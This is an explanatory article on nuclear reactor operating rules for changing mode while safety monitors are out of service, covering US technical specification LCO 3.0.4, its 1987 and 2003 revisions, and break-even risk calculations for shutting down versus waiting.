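# Operating rules for changing mode while safety monitoring is unavailable

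## What is the problem with changing mode when the monitors are out?

Operators of hazardous machines, such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, follow written rules about which equipment must work before they may run the machine. This equipment includes monitors, which are instruments, alarms and programs that report the machine's state or detect that it has become unsafe. Monitors break, and technicians take them out of service for testing and repair. The rules therefore have to cover what the crew may do in the meantime, in particular whether they may change the machine's mode, meaning its defined operating state, such as full power or cold shutdown. The same question arises for AI systems whose developers rely on other software to monitor them.

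Nuclear power has very detailed rules of this kind, called *technical specifications* in the United States. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.36) require each plant to derive them from its safety analysis, and once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them they become an attachment to the plant's operating licence, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text. The NRC also publishes templates, including one for Westinghouse-designed reactors, *Standard Technical Specifications*, whose fifth revision dates from 2021.

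The British name is *operating rules*. They fall under Condition 23 of the nuclear site licence, as numbered in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In the text ONR gives its inspectors, the condition requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case (a documented argument that the plant is safe) for any operation that may affect safety. A further clause quoted by ONR requires the licensee to follow the operating rules at all times. The international term, *operational limits and conditions*, comes from safety guide SSG-70, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA standards advise its member states without binding them. Usage overlaps, and ONR lists "technical specifications" among the names British licensees use.

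The crew on shift cannot rewrite an operating rule when an instrument fails. British licensees need the regulator's approval to alter an approved limit, and ONR's *Review of regulation under licence condition 23* (2016) found that seeking approval for every such change, however minor, had made unnecessary work for the regulator and for EDF, the operator of the reactor fleet. Revising the rules in the United States is costly and can take considerable time, according to the NRC training manual. The drafters therefore have to write in any permission to change mode with a monitor out beforehand, without knowing which monitor will fail or when.

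### The modes of a reactor

In a pressurised water reactor, the core heats water that high pressure keeps liquid, and this water passes on its heat to make steam. The NRC template defines six modes for the reactor according to how close the core is to a self-sustaining chain reaction, how much power it produces, how hot the coolant is, and whether the bolts on the reactor vessel's lid are tight. The chain reaction is measured by k-effective, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction sustains itself when k-effective is 1 and dies away when it is lower.

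| Mode | Name | k-effective | Share of rated power | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | No limit in the definition |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | No limit in the definition |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | – | 350°F (177°C) or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | 200°F (93°C) or less |
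| 6 | Refuelling | – | – | At least one lid bolt not fully tight |

The temperatures are typical values that a plant may replace with its own. The power figures exclude decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. Because of this heat, a reactor in cold shutdown (Mode 5) still needs cooling, and the crew still needs to monitor it.

An upward mode change is a move towards Mode 1, and a downward change is a move towards shutdown. Each mode has its own list of equipment that must work. A downward change removes some requirements but can add others. The template requires the control rods to be aligned only in Modes 1 and 2, and the containment building to be sound only in Modes 1 to 4. But the limit on shutdown margin, which is how far the core is from restarting a chain reaction, takes effect when k-effective drops below 1 in Mode 2 and applies through Mode 5.

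A broken instrument may likewise matter little at full power but a great deal a few hours after the crew has shut the plant down. Pressurised water reactors keep boron in the coolant to absorb neutrons, and if plain water dilutes it during a shutdown, the core can drift back towards a chain reaction. For this reason, the IAEA guide recommends conditions on the detectors that count the few neutrons in a shut-down core. It also recommends paying particular attention to water-level monitoring during shutdown, because a low level can stop the removal of decay heat.

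### One instrument, from failure to repair

A teaching example in the NRC template makes the vocabulary of these rules easier to learn. It concerns a single instrument channel, which is a sensor and the electronics that carry its signal. The version here uses the template's intervals with invented clock times.

When a plant is at full power, its *limiting condition for operation*, the minimum that the licence requires in that mode, is that all the required channels be operable. *Operable* means that a channel can perform its specified safety function and that everything it depends on, such as electrical power and cooling, can support it. A sensor in perfect condition is inoperable if its power supply is dead. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all American reactor licensees, explains that the definition is this broad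 because equipment and its supports can fail in too many combinations for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

At 02:00 one channel starts to give wrong readings, and nobody notices. At 08:00 the crew does a routine channel check, comparing each reading with those of independent channels that measure the same thing, and finds one that does not match. At 08:30 a senior licensed operator on the shift declares the channel inoperable. The *completion time* starts at 08:30 because it normally runs from the operator's determination that the plant does not meet the limiting condition.

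The crew now has a choice of *required actions*. It must either perform a specified check within eight hours and every eight hours after that, or reduce the reactor to half power within eight hours. If it chooses the checks, the first is due by 16:30, with no extension allowed. Later intervals may be extended by a quarter, to ten hours. If the crew misses a check beyond that allowance, it has six hours to bring the plant to hot standby, though doing the overdue check before then cancels the shutdown. Meanwhile, technicians replace the sensor. They may return the channel to service under supervision solely to test it. Once it passes and the operator declares it operable, the plant meets its limiting condition again and the required actions no longer apply.

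The example sets no deadline for the repair, so a crew that kept up its checks could run the plant with the dead channel indefinitely. The rules for other equipment are stricter. In another of the template's examples, a crew with one pump out has seven days to restore it. If the crew misses that deadline, it must bring the plant to Mode 3 within six hours and Mode 5 within 36.

A nuclear plant can keep running for a limited time with one channel out because the remaining channels can usually still do the job. Designers follow the single failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work after any one component fails, so they install spares. With one channel out, the system can no longer tolerate another failure. The NRC letter calls the permitted outage a "temporary relaxation" of the criterion, which gives the plant limited time to repair the equipment before it has to shut down.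 The case for allowing this time is weaker if whatever broke one channel is likely to break the others.

### What a missing instrument takes away

Instruments do three jobs, and the loss of each leaves a different gap.

Monitors trigger automatic protection, inform the operator and keep records, and one sensor can feed all three functions. When a measured value passes a set point, the protection equipment automatically shuts the reactor down or starts a safety system. The IAEA guide classes alarms as information for the operator. They should sound early enough for the crew to correct a problem before the value reaches the automatic set point. The records listed in the guide include the time spent at each power level, releases of radioactive substances, and the pressure and temperature cycles that the cooling circuit has undergone.

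If the crew loses a protective channel, a fast accident may develop too quickly for any person to do the channel's job. If it loses an indicator, a person with a portable gauge may be good enough, provided that conditions change slowly. Losing a recorder is mostly harmless during steady running. But each shutdown and restart is one of the pressure and temperature cycles that wear the pipes, so the record would be missing for the hours that engineers later need to judge that wear. A rule that treats all monitoring the same will be too strict about some of these losses and too lax about others.

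It also matters whether the crew knows that a monitor is not working properly. In the invented case, the plant was short of a channel from 02:00, but the crew had no duty to act until they discovered the fault six and a half hours later. Until then, they could have raised power or changed mode in good faith. With routine checks every 12 hours, and the same allowance of a quarter, such a fault could last 15 hours before the next check was due, and longer if that check missed it.

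This gap is built into the rules. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the manual for its inspectors, states that equipment an operator has declared operable is presumed to remain so until there is evidence to the contrary. It recognises no "indeterminate" state. The presumption is hard to avoid, because a crew that had to prove continually that every instrument worked would have no time for anything else. But it means that a limit on mode changes can apply only to known failures, and testing has to find the others.

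The tests vary in what they can catch. A channel check is a comparison of readings by eye, so it exposes one bad reading among good ones but misses a drift shared by all the channels. An operational test is stronger because technicians inject a signal as close to the sensor as they can and see whether the alarms and trips respond. If a crew finds that it has missed a scheduled test, the NRC template allows at least 24 hours to perform it before the crew must treat the limiting condition as unmet, provided the equipment can reasonably be expected to pass. During that period the crew has no current test result, though it knows of no failure.

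The IAEA says that if operators do not understand the state of the plant, or cannot tell whether it is within its limits, they should bring it to a safe state without delay.

### Two simple rules that both fail

Forbidding entry to any mode until everything on that mode's list works makes sense for a plant that is about to start, but it can prevent a running plant from shutting down. Suppose a reactor is at full power, its shutdown neutron detectors have failed, and hot standby requires those detectors. The rule forbids hot standby, so the crew must keep the reactor at full power, where it has the most heat to remove, because an instrument for monitoring a quieter state is broken. If a pump then begins to leak, the rule prevents the shutdown that the crew needs. American technical specifications avoid this problem by exempting mode changes that are part of a shutdown.

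The opposite rule, to shut down whenever a required monitor is out, can force the crew to change the plant's condition when they are least able to follow the change. To shut down, the crew inserts control rods, adjusts the boron and cools a thick steel vessel, and the plant's limits cover how fast the temperature may change. If the temperature channels have failed, the crew must keep within a cooling rate they cannot read. The last good reading stays roughly accurate for a while on a steady plant, but it is out of date within minutes once conditions start to change. Whether shutting down is worse than waiting depends on the risks of each.

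The rules allow for this to some extent. When a plant is in a condition that its specifications don't cover, the NRC template requires the crew to begin shutting down within 1 hour and to reach Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37, all counted from the start. In the model text that accompanied the NRC letter of 1980, the crew of a pressurised water reactor had to reach hot standby within 1 hour, although the limit for cold shutdown was also 37 hours. The newer version leaves much more room for an orderly shutdown. Where the template uses "immediately" as a deadline, it means without delay and "in a controlled manner".

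Both simple rules go wrong because they give one answer to three separate decisions.

Starting up or moving to a higher mode is nearly always optional. Waiting for the repair loses little besides output, so the rule can be strict here. The IAEA guide recommends stricter equipment requirements for startup after an outage than for power operation, where operators need some flexibility.

When a plant stays in its current mode without the monitor, risk accumulates for as long as the monitor is out. A rule can cap that risk with a completion time or reduce it with *compensatory measures*, temporary substitutes such as manual readings or lower power. The IAEA advises plants to set the permitted outage shorter than their own risk calculations allow, a sensible precaution in case the calculations are wrong.

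The crew needs permission to shut down even after losing almost any monitor, and some guidance on how to manage without it. They also need to know where to stop. In the NRC template, the crew with the failed channel stops at hot standby, with the reactor still hot and under pressure, while a crew whose containment is unsound must continue to cold shutdown.

When the shutdown detectors have failed, the rules could reasonably differ for each decision. They could forbid the crew to start the reactor, allow them to keep it at power while technicians repair the detectors, and allow them to shut it down at any time if someone takes frequent boron samples in place of the detector readings.

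## How do nuclear rules permit a mode change with instruments out of service?

American technical specifications cover start-ups and shutdowns in a single paragraph, limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.4. It governs entry into any mode whose requirements the plant does not currently meet, and it applies to broken pumps and valves as well as broken monitors. It is much stricter about starting up than shutting down, although the NRC relaxed the start-up restrictions in 1987 and again in 2003.

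### The old ban and its exceptions

In the templates of the mid-1980s, a crew could enter a mode only if the plant met every limiting condition for that mode without relying on required actions. Denton (1987), the head of the NRC's reactor office, explained in *Proposed Generic Letter for Short-Term Technical Specification Improvements* that this rule kept crews from starting up with a repair deadline already running. A crew that started with a pump out of service and could not repair it in time would have to shut the plant down again.

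The ban also applied to failures that had no repair deadline. A plant at full power could run indefinitely with the dead channel in the earlier example. But if a leaking pump forced a shutdown, the crew could not return to power after repairing the pump until technicians had also fixed the channel, even though the channel's condition had not changed.

Drafters had dealt with this unevenly, by writing exceptions to LCO 3.0.4 into individual specifications. According to Denton, about two-thirds of the actions in the Westinghouse template that let a plant run indefinitely had such an exception, and the reasons for them were poorly documented.

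In June 1987, the NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), usually called Generic Letter 87-09, offered all light-water reactor licensees a general solution. Plants could choose to amend LCO 3.0.4 so that a crew could enter a mode with equipment out of service if the required actions allowed the plant to stay in that mode indefinitely. The reasoning was that if the required actions make it safe enough for a plant to remain in a mode, they also make it safe enough for the plant to enter that mode.

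That argument is fair for a spare pump but weaker for a monitor. Manual readings every eight hours may be enough at constant power, but conditions can change a great deal between readings while the crew heats the plant and raises its power. The NRC staff cautioned that good practice was to start up with everything working, and that starting with inoperable equipment must be "the exception rather than the rule".

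Failures with a repair deadline stayed under the ban unless a plant already had an individual exception. Denton's staff kept those exceptions because they did not want to take away plants' existing flexibility.

### Which instruments could be out at start-up

The NRC and the industry added many more exceptions when they later rewrote the templates. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (2003) that almost every limiting condition with a completion time of 30 days or more received an exception, as did many with seven days or more.

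The best record of which instruments benefited is a proposal to abolish the exceptions, TSTF's *Increase Flexibility in MODE Restraints* (2002). TSTF is the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry body, and its proposal lists every specification that the change would affect. Three sets of instruments appear under all five of the NRC's reactor templates:

- post-accident monitoring instruments, which show the crew the state of the plant after an accident;
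- the remote shutdown system, a set of indicators and controls for a crew that has to abandon the control room;
- leak-detection instruments, which reveal water escaping from the reactor's cooling circuit.

Hydrogen can build up in the containment after an accident and explode. For hydrogen, the list includes only equipment that removes or mixes the gas. The Westinghouse template of that period had no separate specification for hydrogen monitors. It grouped them with the post-accident instruments, so the same exception applied to them.

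These instruments all provide information to people, and none has to trip the reactor within seconds. But the template for reactors designed by Combustion Engineering also had exceptions for some channels of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, while the Westinghouse template had none for its equivalent. TSTF attributed such differences to wording carried over from older templates and to separate negotiations for each design.

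The rules treat source-range neutron monitors very differently. These are the shutdown detectors from the earlier example, and they also track the chain reaction as it grows during start-up. If both channels fail, Westinghouse-type specifications require the crew to open the reactor trip breakers. These breakers supply the current that holds up the control rods, so opening them drops the rods into the core and keeps them there. Because the crew must raise the rods to start the reactor, they cannot start it while both channels are out of service, even if LCO 3.0.4 would permit the mode change.

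The difference is reasonable. If a leak detector fails, the crew can look for leaks in other ways, and a post-accident instrument is needed only after an accident. But the source-range monitors are the crew's main way of observing the process they are about to start.

### The three routes since 2003

The industry still found the 1987 version too strict. TSTF complained that one nearly finished repair could delay a start-up, and that crews made mistakes when they hurried repairs. It sent the NRC a first proposal in November 1999, and the NRC approved the change in April 2003 after several revisions. The change, numbered TSTF-359, applies to all five templates, but each plant decides whether to adopt it.

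The new paragraph gives a crew three ways to enter a mode with a limiting condition unmet.

Route (a), which dates from 1987, permits a mode change without a risk assessment when the required actions allow the plant to stay in the new mode for an unlimited time.

Some required shutdowns were later revised to end at hot shutdown (Mode 4), because cooling the plant further has its own risks. Under route (a), the revised actions, which let a plant stay in Mode 4 indefinitely, would also let a crew start up into Mode 4 with the same equipment broken. At the NRC's request, TSTF (2009) included a prohibition on using route (a) for these actions at Westinghouse plants.

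Route (b), added in 2003, is the relevant one for equipment with a repair deadline. Plant staff must assess the risk, accounting for all inoperable equipment, and use the result to decide whether entering the new mode is acceptable. They must also arrange measures to control the risk where appropriate, such as rescheduling other work, briefing the shift, speeding up the repair and arranging a backup. Once the plant is in the new mode, the ordinary required actions apply and the completion time limits how long the plant can stay there.

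The NRC justifies route (b) by comparing its risk with the risk accepted at full power. The specifications already let a plant run at full power with a given pump out of service for, say, seven days. If the pump matters no more in the lower modes than at full power, entering those modes without it carries no more risk than the NRC already accepts. An earlier draft, *Editorial Changes and New Pages for Incorporation into TSTF 359* (Hoffman, 2001), reversed this test, describing the permission as generally acceptable for equipment whose loss matters as much or more in the lower modes. TSTF corrected the error in 2002.

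Route (c) applies when the individual specification permits the mode change. In 2003 this meant specifications for values and parameters, such as the radioactivity of the coolant, which a risk assessment of broken equipment does not usually cover. The Westinghouse template now in force, NUREG-1431 Revision 5, which the NRC still lists on its website, is slightly broader and lets the allowance come from an "individual value, parameter, or other Specification". The three routes are otherwise the same in substance as in 2003.

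### How much added risk the rule accepts

The NRC measures the added risk of one such start-up with a simple formula:

added core-damage probability = (R₁ − R₀) × d

R₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage if the fault were permanent, R₀ is the frequency without the fault, and d is the fault's duration in years. If a fault raises the frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the crew takes seven days to repair it, the added probability of core damage is 8 × 10⁻⁵ × 7/365, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

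To find the yearly effect, the NRC multiplies the result for each kind of fault by how often it occurs and adds the products. American plants averaged 2.1 start-ups a year over the five years before the evaluation. If a plant had this hypothetical fault at every start-up, its yearly frequency of core damage would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ higher.

Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC also says that plants should not voluntarily enter any configuration that adds more than 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. A fault would have to raise the yearly frequency of core damage by about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to reach that limit in seven days, which is more than six times the increase in the example.

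The ceiling is probably more useful for pumps and generators than for monitors. Engineers can calculate the effect of losing a pump that cools the core, but a broken indicator mostly changes what operators notice and how they respond, which is harder to quantify. The NRC accepts qualitative assessments, and it requires plants to consider every inoperable item in the technical specifications, even those that their usual risk assessments leave out. For many monitors, the decision is therefore likely to depend on the staff's judgement, and the 10⁻⁵ figure may play little part.

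### A start-up with one leak monitor out

Suppose a plant in cold shutdown has two instruments for detecting leaks. One measures the water level in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building where leaking water collects. The other measures radioactivity in the building's air. The specification requires both in Modes 1 to 4. If the sump sensor fails, the crew has 30 days to restore it and must meanwhile do a water balance every 24 hours, comparing the water added to the cooling circuit with the water known to have left it. The time limits in this example are invented.

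| Time | Mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | 5 | The crew finds the sump sensor dead. The specification does not apply in Mode 5, so no deadline runs. |
| Monday 09:00 | 5 | Engineers finish the risk assessment. Managers approve the start-up and forbid work on the radioactivity monitor until the sensor is back. |
| Monday 12:00 | 4 | The coolant passes 200°F. The specification now applies, and the 30 days begin. |
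| Monday 20:00 | 3 | The coolant passes 350°F. The staff reviewed the assessment beforehand, and the same 30 days keep running. |
| Tuesday 10:00 | 3 | With the temperature steady, the crew does its first water balance. |
| Tuesday 18:00 | 2 | After another review, the crew raises the control rods and starts the chain reaction. |
| Wednesday 02:00 | 1 | Power passes 5%. |
| Wednesday 08:00 | 1 | The crew does the second water balance. |
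| Wednesday 14:00 | 1 | Technicians have replaced and tested the sensor, and an operator declares it operable. The plant has used 50 of its 720 hours. |

If the replacement never arrived, the 30 days would run out at noon on a Wednesday. Under the usual shutdown deadlines, the crew would have to reach Mode 3 by 18:00 that day and Mode 5 by midnight on Thursday.

Before 2003, leak detectors had an exception to the ban, so the crew could have started up at once without assessing the risk. Without that exception, the plant would have stayed in cold shutdown for about two more days. The 2003 change therefore made start-up somewhat harder for instruments with exceptions, but easier for equipment that had been under the ban because of its short deadlines.

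The weak point in this example is the first 22 hours above 200°F. A new leak is more likely then than when conditions are steady, because the pipes are warming and expanding and the pressure is rising, but the crew has only the radioactivity monitor and no water balance. A careful risk assessment would address this, perhaps by calling for someone to inspect the pipes at each stage. LCO 3.0.4 leaves such measures to the plant.

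### Equipment for which the risk route is closed

Some equipment matters more in the lower modes than at full power, and the benchmark argument fails for that equipment. The NRC says this can happen because some accidents occur only in lower modes, others are more likely in those modes, and the plant has fewer systems available to cope in some modes.

Associations of plants with the same reactor design, called owners' groups, went through the stages of a start-up and looked for such equipment. For each stage they considered the state of the plant, the work in progress and the accidents that could begin. The NRC closed route (b) for the items they found. This is the Westinghouse list:

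| Equipment out of service | Risk route closed when entering | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | Modes 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 | Supply electricity if outside power fails |
| Auxiliary feedwater, at plants that need it to start up | Modes 4, 3, 2 and 1 | Supplies water to the steam generators |
| High-head safety injection | Mode 4 | Pumps water into the cooling circuit against high pressure |
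| Cold overpressure protection | Modes 5 and 4 | Keeps high pressure from damaging a cold reactor vessel |
| Residual heat removal | Mode 5 | Removes decay heat from a shut-down core |

The lists for other designs differ in detail, but all include diesel generators. Most of the restrictions are written as notes in the individual specifications. The NRC considered notes unnecessary for entering Modes 5 and 6 because the specifications for those modes require immediate action, so the crew has no period to operate with the fault.

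None of the four lists includes a monitor. In TSTF's 2002 version, supporting systems counted as part of the listed equipment, so an instrument could be excluded if, for example, a diesel generator could not be operable without it. Any other monitor with a repair deadline is a candidate for route (b). This is hard to reconcile with the greater attention that some instruments, such as water-level gauges, deserve when a reactor is shut down.

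One commenter asked the NRC whether the lists were complete and how they compared with the agency's ongoing study of shutdown risk. The NRC answered that the owners' groups had chosen conservatively and that it did not expect a conflict, but it did not compare the lists with the study.

TSTF went beyond the benchmark argument by claiming that moving up usually makes a plant safer. In cold shutdown, electric pumps carry away the decay heat, so cooling stops if the plant loses all its electricity. In the hotter modes, the steam generators can also remove heat, and steam from the plant itself can drive a pump. A crew that leaves cold shutdown therefore gains a form of cooling that still works in a blackout. Hoffman's 2001 draft had even called the whole rule change "risk neutral", because most of the mode changes it allowed would lower the risk.

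The physics is sound, but the claim covers only part of a start-up. The benefit comes when the plant leaves shutdown cooling, and raising power from Mode 2 to Mode 1 does not increase it. Meanwhile, the plant's temperature and pressure rise, and the crew then starts a chain reaction. The NRC observed that most safety systems become more important as power increases. It approved the change on other grounds: the excluded equipment, the repair deadlines, the risk assessments and the small number of start-ups. It also stated that its evaluation did not endorse TSTF's justification. TSTF's 2002 text does not contain the phrase "risk neutral".

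### The clause that leaves shutdowns open

The shutdown exemption, in the last sentence of LCO 3.0.4, covers mode changes that the crew must make to comply with required actions, and any that are "part of a shutdown of the unit". The crew does not need to use any of the three routes for these changes.

Generic Letter 87-09 gave the reasoning when it discussed a companion rule on tests. That rule barred a plant from entering a mode if a test required there was overdue, which could conflict with an order to shut down. Some instruments are needed only in the lower modes, so a crew ordered down from full power might not have tested them recently. The NRC decided that the rule must not block such a shutdown, because delaying it would make an upset more likely and place demands on the safety systems. The NRC also wanted crews to be able to do some tests during the shutdown.

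The 1987 letter covered shutdowns imposed by required actions. A later rewrite of the templates extended the protection to normal shutdowns. This was sensible, because a crew that senses trouble before a deadline forces it to act should not have to prove that the shutdown is compulsory.

The clause permits only the mode change. If the plant reaches hot standby with its shutdown neutron detectors out, it still fails to meet the limiting condition for that mode, and the crew must follow the required actions. The clause itself also does not require the crew to arrange substitute readings before changing mode. That is right in an emergency, but a crew planning a routine shutdown usually has time to prepare. A federal regulation known as the maintenance rule partly fills this gap by requiring the plant to update its risk assessment before changing mode if technicians are working on the failed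 instrument.

The companion rule on tests also changed in 2003, because of a public comment. The NRC's draft would have barred a crew from moving to a higher mode with a test overdue, even within the grace period for missed tests. The NRC agreed that this conflicted with the grace period and removed the bar for that period. A crew may therefore start up during the grace period even if it has missed a monitor's test. If the test will be more than 24 hours late, the plant must also assess the risk.

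The justification goes back to 1987, when the NRC pointed out that the vast majority of tests find equipment in working order. This is a good reason not to shut down a running plant over a missed test, but a weaker one for letting a plant start up, because the crew could usually do the test first.

### What the public asked in 2003

The NRC received eight sets of comments on its draft, four of them from members of the public. The most searching questions were about what a plant might do if it followed the rule's wording but ignored its purpose.

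One commenter asked what would stop a plant from stockpiling risk assessments and planning its start-ups around them, so that broken equipment became normal. The NRC replied that plants could reuse old assessments that fitted the plant's present condition, as long as they reviewed them before each mode change. Another commenter saw no harm in planning start-ups this way, since a risk that is acceptable once should be acceptable every time. But the NRC replied that "any risk, whether large or small, should be incurred only when necessary".

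These replies do not solve the problem. LCO 3.0.4 does not require anyone to track how often a plant uses route (b), or require the plant to show that it had to. The NRC did want each plant to state in its *bases*, the explanatory text that accompanies the specifications, that the new flexibility does not excuse failing to restore equipment first, but this is only advice. The small number of start-ups each year limits the damage but does not stop broken equipment from becoming routine.

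A commenter also asked what in the rule would prevent a plant from starting up with a broken part, using up the whole completion time for the repair, dropping to a mode that does not require the part, writing a new assessment and going up again with a fresh deadline. The NRC conceded that this was "feasible from a legalistic perspective", but said that it would be a sign of a badly run plant and would attract close scrutiny from inspectors.

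The NRC expected plants to use route (b) only when they were very likely to finish the repair in time, but the paragraph does not state that condition. The same commenter asked what would stop a plant from assuming the full completion time in its assessment and hoping to finish the repair within it. The NRC pointed to its performance indicators, which count unplanned shutdowns and power changes, and to the reports that plants must file when the specifications force them to shut down.

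These deter carelessness more than deliberate abuse, because a plant that schedules its shutdown and restart could argue that none of it was unplanned. Cost is probably the better protection, since the plant in the leak-detection example would lose days of output each time it cooled down to restart the time limit. The NRC could have prevented this by adding a sentence to LCO 3.0.4 that carried the elapsed time over from one entry to the next, but it did not.

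The last objection was legal. Route (b) relies on the maintenance rule, which requires plants to assess and manage risk. The commenter noted that the rule does not prescribe a method, require a written record or set a maximum level of risk. The details, including the 10⁻⁵ ceiling, come from industry guidance that the NRC endorses but that does not bind plants by itself, so the commenter doubted that inspectors could enforce it.

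The NRC required each adopting plant to commit in its bases to following the guidance, and to have a formal programme for controlling changes to the bases. It pointed out that LCO 3.0.4 is part of the licence, so a crew that moves up by route (b) without assessing the risk breaks the technical specifications. When a commenter asked how the NRC would enforce its demand that assessments cover all inoperable equipment in the specifications, the agency added the demand to the model bases.

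This settles the case of a plant that makes no assessment, but a poor assessment is harder to deal with. Federal regulations keep the bases separate from the specifications, and the NRC described its guidance as only one way to meet the requirement. An inspector who objected to a thin assessment of a broken monitor would have to show that it was inadequate, and might have no calculated figure to compare with the ceiling. TSTF's 2002 draft would have made this even harder, because it did not require plants to document their assessments for equipment outside the higher-risk lists.

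## When is shutting down more dangerous than waiting?

LCO 3.0.4 allows shutdowns, and other parts of the specifications require one when a repair misses its deadline. This requirement is based on the assumption that a reactor is safer shut down than running. That is usually true, but shutting down also places demands on the plant and may require the equipment that has broken.

On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire nuclear plant in North Carolina, a pressurised water reactor, lost its high-head injection pumps, which force water into the cooling circuit against high pressure. The specifications called for a fairly rapid shutdown. But the same pumps also top up the circuit in normal operation, and coolant shrinks as a reactor cools, so the crew has to add water. The NRC's *Issue 59*, an evaluation of the problem, treats McGuire as a case in which the shutdown would have needed the inoperable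 equipment. The NRC wanted to know whether the crew should have departed from the specifications and kept the plant running if the pumps had stayed out of service, and if so for how long.

### The regulator's calculation

The Pacific Northwest Laboratory compared shutting down with waiting at full power in one hypothetical case it analyzed for the NRC. The analysts assumed that both high-pressure backup injection systems had failed at a boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel. The danger is then a loss of feedwater, the normal supply that replaces the water leaving as steam. Shutting down can disrupt that supply, but the supply can also fail by chance while the plant waits at full power.

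Operating records showed 39 losses at power in 66 reactor-years, or 0.58 a year in the NRC's figures. The chance of a loss on a given day is 0.58/365, or about 0.0016.

The analysts had no direct data on how often a shutdown causes a loss of feedwater, so they estimated it. Boiling water reactors had 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year during start-ups and shutdowns. Assuming 12 shutdowns a year, the analysts put the chance of a disturbance at about 0.01 per shutdown. They then assumed that half of these disturbances happened during the shutdown rather than the start-up, and that half of those cut off the feedwater completely. This gave a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 that a shutdown would cause a complete loss of feedwater.

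| Choice | Chance of losing feedwater | Calculated core-damage frequency (10⁻⁶ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0.0025 | 3.5 |
| Wait 1 day at power | 0.0016 | 2.2 |
| Wait 1.5 days at power | 0.0024 | 3.2 |
| Wait 2 days at power | 0.0032 | 4.3 |

(The NRC's text gives the two-day probability as 0.32, a misprint for 0.0032.)

The analysts then divided the core-damage figures by 30, mainly because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, claimed that the study behind their method had overstated the risk by that factor. This left 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year for shutting down and 7 × 10⁻⁸ for waiting a day. Shutting down still had the higher figure, but the division shrank the difference to only 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

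Shutting down was therefore slightly more dangerous than waiting one day and slightly safer than waiting two. The NRC took this mainly as a sign that the answer depended heavily on the assumptions.

### The break-even time

In every row of the table, the core-damage figure is about 0.0014 times the chance of losing feedwater. The rest of the calculation cancels out of the comparison, which leaves two numbers. Call the chance that the shutdown causes a loss of feedwater q, and the yearly rate of such losses at power λ. The risk of waiting for a time t is about λt. The two choices are equally risky when λt = q, so the break-even time is

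t = q/λ = 0.0025/0.58 years, or about 1.6 days.

In the NRC's results, the two risks become equal at about the same point, between 1.5 and 2 days, although the NRC did not derive this formula. The formula also shows how sensitive those results are to their inputs. The analysts rounded 0.07/12 up from 0.0058 to 0.01. Without the rounding, q is about 0.0015 and the break-even time falls to 0.9 days, so even a one-day wait is slightly worse than shutting down. If the plants behind the data had shut down four times a year instead of 12, the break-even time would be about 2.8 days.

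The comparison also assumes that the technicians finish the repair while the crew waits. If they don't, the crew has to shut down anyway, and the plant has run both risks. Suppose the repair succeeds within the time t with probability r. This extension is not in the NRC's evaluation either, but the algebra is short:

- risk of shutting down now: q
- risk of waiting, then shutting down if the repair fails: λt + (1 − r)q

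Waiting is safer only if λt + (1 − r)q is less than q, which gives a new break-even time of

t = rq/λ.

With the NRC's figures, a repair that is 90% likely to succeed justifies a wait of about 34 hours. At 50% the limit is 19 hours, and at 25% it is 9 hours. A crew that has little idea how to fix the pump should therefore shut down sooner than a crew with the spare part on site. The formula is slightly too strict, because it counts the full wait even if the technicians finish early.

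The calculation leaves out more serious things. It covers only one kind of upset and ignores the restart that follows every shutdown. It treats a loss of feedwater as equally dangerous in both cases, although a core that has just shut down produces much less heat. It also treats the plant as free of risk once it is down, but the fuel still needs cooling. *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, 1993) cites a risk assessment of the Zion plant in Illinois, which found that accidents beginning during shutdown contributed only 5 to 20 times less to the yearly risk of core damage than upsets at power. Because a plant is normally shut down for a small part of the year, the difference in hourly risk is smaller.

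If the shut-down plant runs a risk at a yearly rate σ until the repair is complete, and the repair is certain to succeed, the break-even time becomes q/(λ − σ). When σ is half of λ, the break-even time doubles from 1.6 days to about 3.1. When σ is as large as λ, there is no break-even time, and the crew should stay at power for as long as the repair takes.

### When the missing item is a monitor

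A broken pump does harm only if something else goes wrong and the plant needs the pump, whereas a broken monitor does harm only if something goes wrong and the crew fails to notice. For a monitor, λ and q must therefore include the chance that the crew misses the fault. λ is the yearly rate of faults that the monitor would have revealed, multiplied by the chance that the crew misses them at steady power, and q is the chance that the shutdown causes such a fault, multiplied by the chance that the crew misses it during the shutdown.

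A crew is usually more likely to miss a fault during a shutdown than at steady power, because manual readings go out of date faster when temperature and pressure are changing. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew with portable gauges would miss one fault in ten at steady power and one in two during a shutdown. If faults were as frequent as the feedwater losses in the NRC's example, the break-even time would be five times longer, or about eight days.

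The result depends heavily on which monitor has failed. At full power, the shutdown neutron detectors have almost nothing to detect, so λ is close to zero and a crew planning a routine shutdown should repair them first. By contrast, waiting is dangerous if a channel that trips the reactor within seconds has failed along with its spares, because no person can do its job at power. The plant needs much less of that protection once the control rods are in. A failed leak detector is an intermediate case. Leaks are most dangerous in a hot, pressurised plant, but cooling the pipes stresses them and may start a leak.

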